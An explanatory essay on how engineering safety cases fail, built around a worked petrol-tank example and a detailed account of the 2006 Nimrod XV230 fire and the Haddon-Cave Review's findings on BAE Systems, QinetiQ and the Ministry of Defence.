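# How Safety Cases Fail: Lessons from the Nimrod Review and Other Accidents

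## What is a safety case, and what counts as a failure of one?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. In Britain, the operators of nuclear power stations, offshore oil platforms, chemical plants and railways write safety cases, and the Ministry of Defence requires them for its aircraft, ships and land vehicles. A regulator or an outside assessor then looks for flaws in the argument. The method has spread to cars and medical devices, and more recently to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some safety cases have turned out to be badly mistaken, and engineers learned much of what they know about how these arguments fail from public inquiries that examined several of them in detail.

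The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, the guidance for British military aircraft, also requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". It reduces the contents to five questions: what the system is and where it will operate, what could go wrong, how bad that could be, what anyone has done or could do about it, and what happens if it goes wrong anyway. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry into the loss of the RAF aircraft Nimrod XV230 in 2006, compared a safety case to a case in court. The difference, the Military Aviation Authority explains, is that nobody presumes the system innocent, so its owner has to prove it safe.

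The *duty holder* is the person or organisation legally answerable for the risk. Offshore, this is the company that runs the platform; in British military flying, it is a named individual. The *hazard log* records identified hazards, their assessed risk, and whether anyone has dealt with each one. The *safety case report* summarises the safety case at one point in time. People often call the report "the safety case", but Tim Kelly of the University of York, whose 1998 work the manual relies on, used that term for the whole argument and everything behind it, including test results and design information. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002), a review by an Australian offshore safety official, mentions older nuclear installations whose cases ran to thousands of separate documents. A busy manager will read the report first, and it can be clear and well written even when the underlying argument is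 bad.

### A fuel tank, argued safe

Suppose a company fills a 1,000-cubic-metre petrol tank by pipeline and claims that the tank will not overflow during a delivery. The company relies on an overfill alarm and breaks its claim into three smaller ones.

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The alarm sounds when the tank holds 900 m³ | Monthly test records |
| An operator who hears the alarm closes the inlet valve within 6 minutes | Timed drills, the slowest of which took 6 minutes |
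| The last 100 m³ take 12 minutes to fill | Calculation: 100 m³ ÷ 500 m³ per hour = 0.2 hours |

The argument is the reasoning that connects these, in this case that the valve closes with six minutes to spare because six minutes is less than twelve. Kelly points out that an argument is unfounded without evidence, and that evidence also needs an argument to explain it. An inspector who has only the drill sheets can't tell whether six minutes is fast enough or disastrously slow.

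Now suppose the pipeline company fits bigger pumps, and petrol arrives at 1,200 cubic metres an hour. The calculation assumed 500, but nobody had recorded that assumption. The last 100 cubic metres now fill in five minutes. The alarm works, and the operator responds as quickly as in the slowest drill. About 20 cubic metres of petrol still overflow in the sixth minute, although every test record and drill sheet in the file remains accurate.

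Somebody could have caught this by asking what happens if the fuel comes in faster. Engineers call a stated reason why a claim might be false, or its evidence insufficient, a *defeater*. This one would have been easy to address by setting the alarm to sound at 760 cubic metres, which gives the same twelve minutes at the new rate.

For systems bigger than the tank, the chain of claims is hard to follow in prose, so many engineers draw it as a diagram. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) breaks a top safety claim into sub-claims and links them to evidence, with separate boxes for context and assumptions. The pumping rate would have had its own box only if someone had thought to include it. The Military Aviation Authority is clear that drawing a diagram is no substitute for thinking through the argument. It made its own example in PowerPoint, and it would rather have an argument from a team that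 includes operators and maintainers than one from a lone expert in the software.

### How safe is safe enough

No tank is perfectly safe, so the claim says "acceptably". The British test, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), requires the duty holder to keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would grossly outweigh the benefit.

Suppose that, at the tank's old pumping rate, an overflow and fire has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year and would do £10 million of harm. The expected harm is £10,000 a year, or £200,000 over twenty years, ignoring any discount for time. An automatic shut-off valve that prevents nine-tenths of this harm is worth £180,000. If the valve costs £50,000, the company has to fit it. At £250,000 the valve costs more than it is worth, but hardly *grossly* more, so the company should probably still fit it. At £5 million, about 28 times what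 the valve is worth, the company can decline to fit it and call the risk ALARP.

According to the slides *Introduction to Safety Case Presentation*, engineers seldom do this calculation and mostly apply established good practice and standards instead. When they do calculate, there is reason to distrust the result. Wilkinson describes a gas platform whose main export pipeline ran through a corridor beside the accommodation block. A quantitative risk assessment, which estimates the chance of an accident from failure data, appeared to show that nothing needed changing. Good engineering practice supported making changes, and the platform ended up with stronger blast walls, better pipe supports and an automatic system for venting the gas.

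For British military aircraft, the duty holder must show that the risk is both ALARP and tolerable, since a risk can be too expensive to reduce further and still be too high to accept.

### Three ways to regulate

Under prescriptive rules, the regulator specifies the solution. Wilkinson gives the example of a 1965 British regulation that forbade anyone to use a power press, after setting its tools, until an appointed person had tested every safety device on it. The rule and its enforcement were credited with a dramatic fall in accidents. Wilkinson doubts that anyone researched which of the two was responsible, but suspects that the rule would have done less without the inspectors. A prescriptive rule for the tank might read "fit an alarm at 90 per cent of capacity". The company would fit the alarm and an inspector would check it, but neither would have to consider the pumping rate.

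In a safety case regime, the operator must find the hazards, choose the controls and argue that its activity is safe. A regulator examines the argument and can ask about specific equipment, such as pumps. Once the regulator accepts the case, it becomes an offence to run the site in any other way, so the operator has in effect written binding rules for itself. For this reason, Wilkinson doesn't call the regime self-regulation, though some people do.

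Under delegated certification, a manufacturer's own staff make safety findings on the regulator's behalf. The regulator sets the requirements, and the manufacturer's engineers sign off that the design meets them. These engineers know the design far better than a visiting inspector could, but the manufacturer pays them. American regulators certify airliners, including the Boeing 737 MAX, partly in this way. Civil aviation also has no single safety case for an aircraft in service. The manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each argue that their own part is safe. The Military Aviation Authority thinks this division works because commercial aircraft fly in a stable, well-understood environment.

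Safety cases began in British nuclear licensing. A fire at the Windscale plutonium plant in 1957 led to the first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate, and an Act of 1965 set up licences whose standard conditions include an adequate safety case (Nuclear Engineering International, *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*). The offshore oil industry did without them until after 6 July 1988, when explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 men. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that senior managers at the operator, Occidental, had been too easily satisfied that all was well. Government inspectors had visited regularly and found faults, some of which led to successful prosecutions, but Cullen felt that the system put too little weight on auditing how Occidental managed safety, according to the energy secretary's statement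 to Parliament (Hansard, 1990). He also objected that the rules imposed solutions instead of setting objectives, and Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported his worry that compliance would take precedence over wider safety. The first of his 106 recommendations was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation (quoted in Thompson and Taylor, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, 2018). He expected some detailed rules to remain. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) stresses that he wanted the safety case first to assure the operator itself, and only secondarily to satisfy the regulator. Regulations followed in 1992. The transition ended on 30 November 1995, after which nobody could lawfully run an installation on the UK continental shelf without an accepted safety case (Health and Safety Executive, *An interim evaluation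 of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*, 1995).

### Four kinds of failure

A safety case can fail without an accident. If the operators had always happened to reach the valve in four minutes, the tank could have run for decades on a false calculation. An accident can also happen to a system whose safety case was sound, because ALARP allows some risk to remain. It seems better to say that a safety case fails when people rely on it for more confidence than the facts justify.

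The most obvious way a safety case can fail is by being wrong. The tank's safety case became wrong when the pumps changed. A case can also be wrong because its writers missed a hazard, misjudged a probability or cited evidence that had little to do with the claim.

A safety case can also be right while operations depart from it, as when the tank's alarm keeps going off for no reason and somebody disconnects it. Wilkinson wrote that accidents mostly happen because operators fail to meet the standards they set themselves, but he gave no count. He was a safety official, and this finding is convenient for a regulator because it places the fault after the regulator accepted the case. He did acknowledge that a regulator would rightly share the blame if it had accepted a control that clearly could not work. He also reported finding poorly run installations with good safety cases and well-run installations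 with poor ones.

Sometimes nobody capable examines the case. The tank's inspector, for example, knows the law but has never calculated a filling rate. Poor review doesn't cause a spill by itself, but it lets a false assumption stand. It probably also makes false assumptions more common, because operators prepare a case more carefully when they expect a competent challenge. Sujan and colleagues found that regulators as well as companies can lack experience with safety cases, and that inexperience can produce overcomplicated ones written mainly to satisfy the rules. The North Sea had no safety cases to examine before Piper Alpha, but it shows how thin oversight can get. In the Commons debate on Cullen's report, the opposition's Frank Dobson told the minister that eight full-time field inspectors had covered 217 installations. The minister replied, according to Hansard, that the number of inspectors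 had doubled to 60 since 1980, so the two men were evidently counting different people or different years.

The remaining possibility is that the hazard lies outside the scope of the case. Kelly held that nobody can argue for safety without specifying the context of use, so every safety case has a boundary beyond which there is no argument. The tank's case covers overflow during a pipeline delivery. It does not cover a flood that lifts the tank off its base, but that omission does not make any statement in the case false. A clear boundary at least helps people notice when a new use falls outside it.

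It can be hard to tell whether a safety case is wrong or a hazard is outside its scope. If the company had written "this argument holds for deliveries of up to 500 cubic metres an hour", the new pumps would have taken the tank outside the case's scope, and anyone could have seen that. The company left out the limit, so the case was wrong. Several of the real accidents below involve more than one kind of failure.

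### The accidents

| Accident | Safety case regime? | Who accepted that it was safe enough |
|---|---|---|
| RAF Nimrod XV230, 2006 | Yes | Ministry of Defence |
| Montara oil well, Timor Sea, 2009 | Yes | Australian offshore regulators |
| Space Shuttles Challenger, 1986, and Columbia, 2003 | No | NASA managers, in reviews before flight |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | No | US aviation regulator, partly through Boeing's staff |
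| Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, 2011 | No | Japanese nuclear regulator |
| Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, 2010 | No | US offshore regulator, through permits |
| Uber self-driving test car, 2018 | No | Uber itself |
| Cruise driverless taxi, 2023 | No | California regulators, through permits |

Nimrod fits the first group a little loosely, because the Ministry of Defence both flew the aircraft and regulated it.

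The accidents marked "No" are still relevant, because in each one somebody argued that it was safe enough to launch, fly, drill or drive, and somebody with authority accepted the argument. In Uber's case, the company did both. Slides for a launch review contain claims and evidence even if nobody calls them a safety case, and they can fail in the same four ways. But these accidents aren't evidence against safety case regimes, because no such regime was in force. Of the accidents in the table, only Nimrod and Montara can be evidence against them.

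## How did the Nimrod safety case pass a fatal fire hazard as tolerable?

British engineers developed the Nimrod, a four-engined RAF aircraft for searching the sea, from the De Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner. XV230 was the first Nimrod to enter service, on 2 October 1969. On 2 September 2006, it caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a hot-air duct and ignited. The aircraft's safety case, then less than two years old, listed the danger of fire at that duct as Hazard H73 and rated the risk "Tolerable".

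In December 2007 the defence secretary asked Haddon-Cave to look into the wider causes. The summary of his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. It calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concludes that a careful one would have prevented the loss. The Military Aviation Authority now uses the Nimrod safety case as the example in its manual's chapter on common pitfalls.

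### The fire over Helmand

XV230 was on a routine mission over Helmand Province and had just taken on fuel from a Tristar tanker. Haddon-Cave (2013) described what followed in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech to the offshore oil industry. Within 90 seconds of finishing refuelling, the crew got two warnings almost at once, one of fire in the bomb bay and one of smoke or hydraulic mist in the elevator bay. Within a minute the aircraft lost cabin pressure. Within two minutes the camera operator reported flames coming from the rear of the starboard engines. The pilots sent a Mayday and turned towards Kandahar airfield. Six minutes after the first warning, a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode at about 3,000 feet.

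The crew followed their training but could not fight the fire, which had started in a part of the lower fuselage that they couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. They also didn't know at first how serious it was, because the aircraft lacked adequate equipment for reporting fires, according to FlightGlobal's account of the RAF Board of Inquiry.

The Board had little physical evidence because enemy forces cut short the examination of the crash site and most of the wreckage later disappeared. The recovery team had, however, taken photographs and brought back recording equipment. After seven months the Board concluded that fuel had probably escaped during air-to-air refuelling, or leaked from a coupling or pipe, and had collected in the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay, a compartment where the hot duct ignited it. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch and the US Air Force Safety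 Center confirmed the Board's main conclusions.

Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct ignited the fuel, but he was less certain where the fuel came from. New evidence persuaded him that an overflow during refuelling was the most likely source, followed by a leaking coupling. He thought it much less likely that the duct had failed first and damaged a coupling. The timing somewhat supports the overflow theory if the first warnings came within 90 seconds of refuelling. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* puts the gap at eleven minutes, but in FlightGlobal's account of the Board's report the fire broke out immediately after refuelling, so the shorter figure is probably right.

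The coroner reached a different finding on where the fuel came from, and he recommended grounding the Nimrod fleet until the RAF had made certain repairs. Haddon-Cave rejected both because he thought the evidence didn't support the finding and the coroner had misunderstood ALARP, the test of whether a risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

The "Tolerable" rating for H73 was wrong whether the fuel came from an overflow or a coupling. H73 concerned the duct as a cause of fire, and in all of Haddon-Cave's possible sequences the fuel ignited at the duct.

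### How fuel and heat came to share a compartment

A dry bay is a space near a fuel tank that is supposed to stay free of fuel. The Nimrod's No. 7 dry bay became dangerous in stages, through design flaws that Haddon-Cave traced to three dates.

In about 1969 the original manufacturer, Hawker Siddeley, fitted the cross-feed duct. It carried hot compressed air from a running engine to a stopped one, so that crews could shut down engines in flight and restart them later. According to SPE, the petroleum engineers' society, the duct lay close to fuel pipes and ran through the bottom of the bay, where any leaking fuel would collect. Haddon-Cave gave the temperature of the hot-air pipes as 400 degrees, and kerosene can ignite without a spark well below that.

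In about 1979 British Aerospace, which later became part of BAE Systems, added a supplementary conditioning pack that used the same hot air to provide extra air conditioning. According to an anonymous post in *Nimrod Airworthiness*, a thread on a pilots' forum, the cross-feed duct had to be full of hot air whenever the pack was running. An anonymous post is weak evidence, but the Board and Haddon-Cave both treated the duct and the pack's pipework as one connected system, and Haddon-Cave thought the most probable point of ignition was a muff on the pack's part of that system. If the post is right, the assumption that the duct was hot only while an engine was restarting stopped being true once the pack was fitted. In the previous section's petrol tank example, an assumption also stopped being true when the company fitted bigger pumps.

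In about 1989 British Aerospace fitted permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling. The danger had until then come mainly from leaks, but fuel could now also escape during refuelling. The Board thought that fuel venting from the No. 1 tank had probably started the fire in XV230.

The RAF had plenty of experience with fuel leaks on Nimrods. Haddon-Cave said that leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not caused alarm, and the Board found that the Ministry of Defence had failed to recognise the full risk for around two decades. In *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, the Review's chapter on the Ministry, Haddon-Cave wrote that the Ministry did not monitor leak trends properly or analyse past duct failures.

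A more specific warning came in November 2004, when the conditioning pack's duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". The rupture was a good reason to examine what surrounded the duct, and anyone who did would have found fuel couplings. This was true even though a duct failure probably didn't cause the accident to XV230, as it was the least likely of his three explanations. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that nobody considered what the rupture meant for the rest of the fleet or for the safety case. The Ministry tended to treat incidents as one-offs, and had also failed to ask whether fuel leaks on Harriers and Tornados might be relevant to the Nimrod.

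The safety case was still unfinished in November 2004. Nobody needed to reopen an old file to take account of XV227.

### What BAE Systems left undone

In September 2002 the Ministry of Defence made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft, including old ones. BAE Systems had started work on the Nimrod safety case in 2001. It carried out the first two phases, and the Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the Ministry group that looked after the fleet's support and airworthiness, was responsible for the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The safety case cost £400,000 in total, according to Aerossurance.

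The manufacturer knew the design, the project team was responsible for the aircraft, and a third party could check the work. Even so, when BAE Systems handed over its reports in 2004, it had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified".

A hazard is open until somebody has shown that the risk from it is under control, and unclassified until somebody has decided how serious that risk is. The percentages of open and unclassified hazards shouldn't be added together, because a hazard could be both, as H73 was. It would also be strange to close a hazard without rating it. If all the unclassified hazards were also open, BAE Systems had dealt with 60 of every 100 hazards, rated another 10 without resolving them, and neither rated nor resolved the remaining 30. Three-quarters of the open hazards would then have had no risk rating.

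BAE Systems was wrong to present the work as finished while hazards were still open. For many of these hazards, it offered only a vague recommendation that somebody should do "further work". Open entries in a hazard log can be an honest record of unfinished work, and a log that has them is much better than one where every entry was closed to meet a deadline.

Haddon-Cave also found the completed part unreliable. He described both phases as badly planned and managed, with rushed work and cut corners, and found errors of fact and analysis and risks in the wrong category. The team's customers could not have fixed the safety case just by working through the open entries.

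### The handover meetings

BAE Systems met the project team and QinetiQ in 2004 to hand over its work. Haddon-Cave concluded that the company's representatives gave the misleading impression that they had completed the task properly, and that they deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open and unclassified. He said this conduct raised questions about the ethical culture at BAE Systems.

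The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* quotes some of Haddon-Cave's findings on individual managers. He found that one was "prepared to draw a veil over the incomplete nature of the work", and that another was prepared to let the customer receive a deliberately misleading impression of how complete it was. He also found that the head of the company's Nimrod work had not been open about the large gaps in the analysis.

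But the project team and QinetiQ had access to BAE Systems' written reports as well as what people told them at the meetings. A careful reader would probably have noticed the repeated recommendations for further work in a job that was supposedly complete. The project team did not read the reports carefully or check them in any other way, and the QinetiQ representatives who signed off the work had not read any of them.

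QinetiQ did not behave like an auditor. Haddon-Cave called its approach "fundamentally lax and compliant" and found that it had never clarified its role. It sent someone without an adequate briefing to the critical handover meeting. Its representatives asked no intelligent questions there, gave the customer no proper advice, and did not check whether BAE Systems had rated risks appropriately or supplied evidence that they had been reduced. QinetiQ then signed off the work, contrary to the relevant regulations and standards.

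Some of this confusion began with the customer, whose project team should have appointed an Independent Safety Advisor to audit the safety case but failed to do so properly. Such an advisor, more generally called an independent safety assessor, is a person or firm outside the project who examines its safety case. QinetiQ was described as independent, but apparently nobody there understood that the job was to look for what was wrong. The company could have asked what its role was, and Haddon-Cave held it responsible for leaving the question unsettled. This seems fair, because other people rely on an independent adviser's signature, whatever the adviser understands by it.

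The project team had also left a relatively junior person to manage the safety case day to day, without enough supervision. It didn't follow its own safety management plan, and it failed to bring the people who flew and maintained Nimrods into BAE Systems' work. Those people were well placed to know when the conditioning pack was running and what condition the pipes were in.

### From "Unclassified" to "Tolerable"

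After the handover, the project team had to assign a final risk category to each hazard that BAE Systems had left, a step the Ministry called "sentencing". BAE Systems had handed over H73 with no rating and no proper assessment. The team rated it "Tolerable", but Haddon-Cave concluded that the risk was plainly not tolerable.

Engineers usually rate a risk by combining how bad the outcome would be with how likely it is. A fuel fire in an inaccessible part of an aircraft in flight belongs in the worst severity category, so it can be rated tolerable only if somebody judges it to be very unlikely. Army Technology reported that George Baber, who led the project team, told the coroner that the possibility of an explosion in the dry bay had been graded "improbable".

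Accounts differ on when H73 was classified. According to a BBC report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, Baber described a meeting in August 2004 where participants identified and categorised hazards. In Haddon-Cave's account, H73 was still unclassified when BAE Systems handed over its work, and the project team rated it afterwards. His sequence is probably more reliable, because he had two years and far more documents.

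Several conditions could have made a fire in the bay improbable, or at least survivable. The table compares them with the bay as it actually was.

| Feature of the bay | What would have supported a low rating | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Fuel almost never gets in | Couplings inside the bay could leak, and an overflow during refuelling could reach it |
| Use of the duct | The duct is hot only briefly, when an engine restarts | The duct also carried hot air whenever the conditioning pack ran, according to the forum post |
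| Insulation | Insulation covers all the hot metal | The Board concluded that the fuel touched an exposed part of the duct |
| Fire detection | The crew learns at once where the fire is | Fire-reporting equipment was inadequate, and the first warnings came from the bomb bay and elevator bay |
| Fire suppression | The crew or an automatic system can put the fire out | The crew could not reach the bay, and it had no automatic system |

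A mistake about how often the duct is hot can greatly change the estimated risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that fuel gets into the bay once in every 10,000 flying hours and the duct is hot for one hour in 50. If the two are independent, they will coincide about once in 500,000 hours. If the duct is actually hot half the time, they will coincide about once in 20,000 hours, which is 25 times as often. Even this calculation understates the risk, because fuel that pools at the bottom of the bay may still be there when the duct next heats up.

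The Ministry could not have measured the real probabilities from its own records as they stood, because it had neither tracked leak trends nor analysed old duct failures. Haddon-Cave described the basis on which the team classified the remaining risks as "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic". More senior people could easily have taken the word "Improbable" for the result of an analysis, because it sounds like one.

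Baber told the inquest that the Nimrod would not have passed as safe to fly if his team had known then what it knew later. He also admitted mistakes in the hazard assessment, and Army Technology reported that he called it a "fundamental design flaw" to have fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot-air pipe. His point about hindsight has some force for the refuelling overflow, since the evidence that made it the leading theory emerged only after the Board had finished. It is much weaker for the couplings and the pipe, because they had been in the same compartment for decades and the safety case already listed the danger as a numbered hazard.

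It seems that the safety case was wrong about H73 and that nobody capable examined it. The hazard was within its scope. The failure on the refuelling system was more basic, because the safety case missed a risk, introduced by the modification, that a proper assessment would have identified.

Haddon-Cave was confident that a competent safety case would have led the Ministry to deal with these risks in time. This is harder to establish than the errors themselves. Somebody would have had to identify the danger, and somebody with authority would then have had to spend money or restrict flying. The reaction to XV227 casts doubt on the second step. But the Ministry would have found it difficult to keep flying with an intolerable catastrophic risk written in its own safety case, and it could have limited refuelling or the use of the conditioning pack while engineers worked on a permanent solution.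 He was probably right that the loss was avoidable, but nobody can know that a better safety case would have prevented it.

### "Safe anyway"

Three organisations with different interests all left the same gap in the safety case. Haddon-Cave attributed this mainly to a belief among the people involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. To someone who believed this, the safety case only recorded what everyone already knew, and an unfinished entry in it was a clerical matter.

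This belief helps explain the conduct at the handover. On Haddon-Cave's account, the BAE Systems manager who was prepared to "draw a veil" over the gaps assumed that the aircraft was safe whether or not the work was complete, so he did not think he was concealing a danger to the crews. The project team and QinetiQ also assumed the aircraft was safe, which gave them less reason to read the reports with suspicion.

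The belief was partly reasonable, because long service is evidence of an aircraft's safety. But the Nimrod of 2004 differed somewhat from the aircraft that had entered service in 1969. It had carried the conditioning pack for about 25 years and permanent refuelling equipment for about 15, so the full combination of hazards had existed for roughly half as long as people imagined. By 2004 the RAF was also using its Nimrods much more heavily, in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq.

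In his 2013 speech, Haddon-Cave listed two further assumptions that reinforced the first. People assumed that the Ministry's safety system was effective because it was elaborate, and that they could relax once they had given the safety case to the aircraft's original manufacturer. Each organisation therefore had another to rely on. The project team, which Haddon-Cave said had "outsourced its thinking", relied on BAE Systems' expertise and QinetiQ's independence. QinetiQ signed off work that it assumed was in order.

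His account of what people believed depends partly on interviews after the accident, when those involved had a reason to say they had all thought the aircraft was safe. His account is still more plausible than the idea that so many engineers and officers knew of a serious fire risk and ignored it.

### Who was responsible, and what they replied

Haddon-Cave held that BAE Systems and the project team each bore "substantial responsibility" for the failure of the safety case, and that QinetiQ bore a share. He criticised ten people by name: three from BAE Systems, three from the project team, two from QinetiQ, and two senior officers who had run the Ministry's logistics organisation during years of cuts and reorganisation.

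Haddon-Cave said expressly that those pressures explained the project team's failures but did not excuse them. Baber's job at the time was described as "awesome", in the sense of overwhelming. Baber told the Review that he had sometimes lacked supervision, and that he felt "abandoned" when the Ministry removed the tier of airworthiness management above him. Haddon-Cave accepted that the savings they had to deliver had distracted Baber and Wing Commander Michael Eagles, another member of the team, but he still found that both had given the safety case less personal attention than it needed.

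The Ministry accepted blame quickly. When the Ministry published the Board's report in December 2007, Des Browne, then defence secretary, acknowledged that the Board had identified failings (Ministry of Defence's *Publication of the Board of Inquiry (BOI) Report* (2007)). On the day the Review came out, Bob Ainsworth, by then defence secretary, apologised again to everyone involved on behalf of the Ministry and the RAF (Ministry of Defence's *MOD responds to publication of Nimrod review* (2009)).

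The companies were more guarded at first. BAE Systems stated that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. This is strictly true, because most of the wreckage is gone, but it doesn't answer the criticism of the safety case, which would have been bad even if XV230 had landed safely. QinetiQ asked for time to digest the report and promised to learn from it.

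A fuller statement, apparently also from BAE Systems, appears in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*. The company accepts full responsibility for "failings in our application of our internal processes" between 2001 and 2004, and apologises "unreservedly". That is a real admission, but it describes something much less serious than deliberately misleading a customer.

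Some people think Haddon-Cave blamed the wrong officers. *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, a campaigner's website, argues that the Ministry's airworthiness system had been failing since well before 1998. It also argues that the officers named in the Review had no right of reply and took the blame for problems they had inherited. Unusually for such an important inquiry, the Review had no statutory powers, sat in Ministry of Defence premises and included staff on loan from the Ministry. Pennington points this out in *Normalisation of Deviance*, though he thought the Review's conclusions left no doubt about its independence.

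The campaigner is right that much of the danger existed before the people Haddon-Cave named were involved. The duct had been in the bay since about 1969. But this is a stronger defence of the two logistics chiefs, whose connection with H73 was indirect, than of the project team, which had BAE Systems' reports and approved the work without reading them carefully.

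## How does a safety case turn into paperwork?

The Nimrod safety case took four years and produced a lot of paper. Haddon-Cave called the result *paper safety*, meaning documents that declare a system safe without making it safer. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, he described the problem as general. He thought military safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they gave a false sense of security.

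Probably nobody sets out to produce paper safety. People can arrive at it through a series of steps that each seem reasonable.

### How effort moves to the document

Regulators require something that people can deliver by a date, because they can't just order an aircraft to be safe. Early Ministry of Defence guidance defined a safety case as "a comprehensive and structured set of documentation", according to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*. A project team that took this literally could meet the requirement by filing the documents. The manual corrects the definition by stating that documents are only the usual way to present a safety case. Britain's nuclear regulator still uses the older kind of definition. *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for inspectors, uses "safety case" to cover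 "the totality of the documentation" that a company develops to demonstrate safety, although it also asks for a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence.

Somebody then has to check the work, and checking the document is much easier than checking whether the system is safe. Suppose a hazard log has 300 entries. An auditor can confirm in an afternoon that every entry has a risk rating and a signature. Checking whether one rating is right may mean reading years of maintenance records and talking to the people who repair the aircraft. An auditor who checked only for completeness would have found nothing wrong with the Nimrod safety case's entry for a leak from a fuel coupling, which put the likelihood at once in a million flying hours. By 2006, the Military Aviation Authority notes, operational Nimrods were leaking about once a fortnight.

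People put their effort where others will check it. An hour spent filling in a missing rating brings the safety case closer to completion, while an hour spent inspecting the aircraft may reveal a new hazard, which means more work and perhaps a missed deadline. Drew Rae and David Provan, who research how organisations manage safety, distinguish "safety work", which people do in the name of safety, from the "safety of work", which is how safe the job actually is. They and their colleagues call safety work that doesn't contribute to the safety of operations "safety clutter". Managers can easily count safety work, such as finished reports and completed audits, so they can mistake it for the safety of work.

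Once a safety case exists, it can stop people from looking further. The Nimrod safety case listed a fire detection and suppression system as protection for the compartment where the fatal fire started, but there was no such system. The Military Aviation Authority points out that this false claim could have discouraged people from thinking harder about a fire there. An engineer who might otherwise have asked how the crew would put out a fire could find a reassuring answer in the safety case.

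It is hard to tell how much this last step contributed to the loss of XV230. Haddon-Cave found that the organisations involved already believed the Nimrod was safe, so this belief is at least as likely to have caused the poor paperwork as to have resulted from it. The safety case also can't have reassured many people at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' home base, because very few of them knew it existed. If it gave anyone false confidence, it was probably the managers and officials further from the aircraft, who had less chance to notice that it was wrong.

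### Twelve shortcomings and seven traps

Haddon-Cave listed twelve shortcomings of military safety cases. He also endorsed seven "traps" that Tim Kelly had described in *Are Safety Cases Working?* (2008), an article for a newsletter on safety-critical systems. The two lists overlap, and a few causes account for most of the items.

| Cause | Haddon-Cave's shortcomings | Kelly's traps |
|---|---|---|
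| Length and presentation | Excessive length; obscure language; as much attention to trivial hazards as to catastrophic ones; disproportionate cost | The illusion of pictures |
| Writing the case after the design is finished | "Archaeology" in old design records; ignoring the effects of age | The apologetic safety case |
| Compliance as the aim | Cases written only to comply; arguments that assume the system is safe | The document-centric view; prescriptive safety cases; the approximation to the truth |
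| Checks that stop at the paper | Audits of process instead of substance | Too few people with the skill to challenge a case |
| No input from operators | Operators and maintainers left out; routine outsourcing | None |
| No upkeep | Cases that nobody updates and few people can consult | Safety case "shelf-ware" |

**Length and presentation.** Haddon-Cave thought that a safety case's bulk often served as "invoice justification" for its writers and gave it a "thud factor". Diagrams can impress people in the same way. He had seen Goal Structuring Notation drawings that were yards long, and Kelly uses the term "illusion of pictures" for the overconfidence that people get from a complex, coloured diagram. Suppose an engineer had drawn the Nimrod safety case as 400 linked boxes, one of which read "An automatic system puts out any fire in this compartment". The box would have looked the same whether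 or not the aircraft had such a system, and a reader impressed by the diagram might never have checked.

Some aircraft entered service decades before anyone required a safety case. Many of their owners hired consultants to search old design and compliance documents and reconstruct the case that somebody should have written at the time. Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid thought this was counterproductive. They thought owners should look for the hazards that exist now, starting from how people operate the system, and find out which controls are inadequate. A case built from old drawings also describes the aircraft as it was when new. The Nimrod safety case relied on insulation to keep the surface of the hot-air ducts cool, but the insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in some areas and was missing from some parts of the ducting.

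New systems can have a similar problem if the writers start too late. In what Kelly called an "apologetic" safety case, they discover a fault after the design is final and look for a reason to accept it: "X doesn't quite work as intended, but it's OK because..." Suppose the company in the first section learns, after building its petrol tank, that the overfill alarm sticks in cold weather. Replacing the alarm would mean emptying the tank, so the company argues that the fault is acceptable because an operator reads the level gauge every hour. At the original pumping rate, the last 100 cubic metres take twelve minutes to fill, so a reading would fall within those minutes only one time in five. If the company had begun the safety case while it was choosing the alarm, it could have bought a different one. The Office for Nuclear Regulation reports that nuclear operators, too, sometimes make a decision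 first and then add an argument that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

Writers who want mainly to satisfy a standard tend to go through it clause by clause. Kelly warned that organisations should worry when all the safety cases from one industry start to look the same. Haddon-Cave reported that secretaries at consultancy firms had prepared some of the military ones. This approach produces claims that are neat but not quite true. Kelly gives the example of a diagram with the claim "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and the hazard log as evidence. In 2004, 40 per cent of the hazards in the Nimrod's log were still open.

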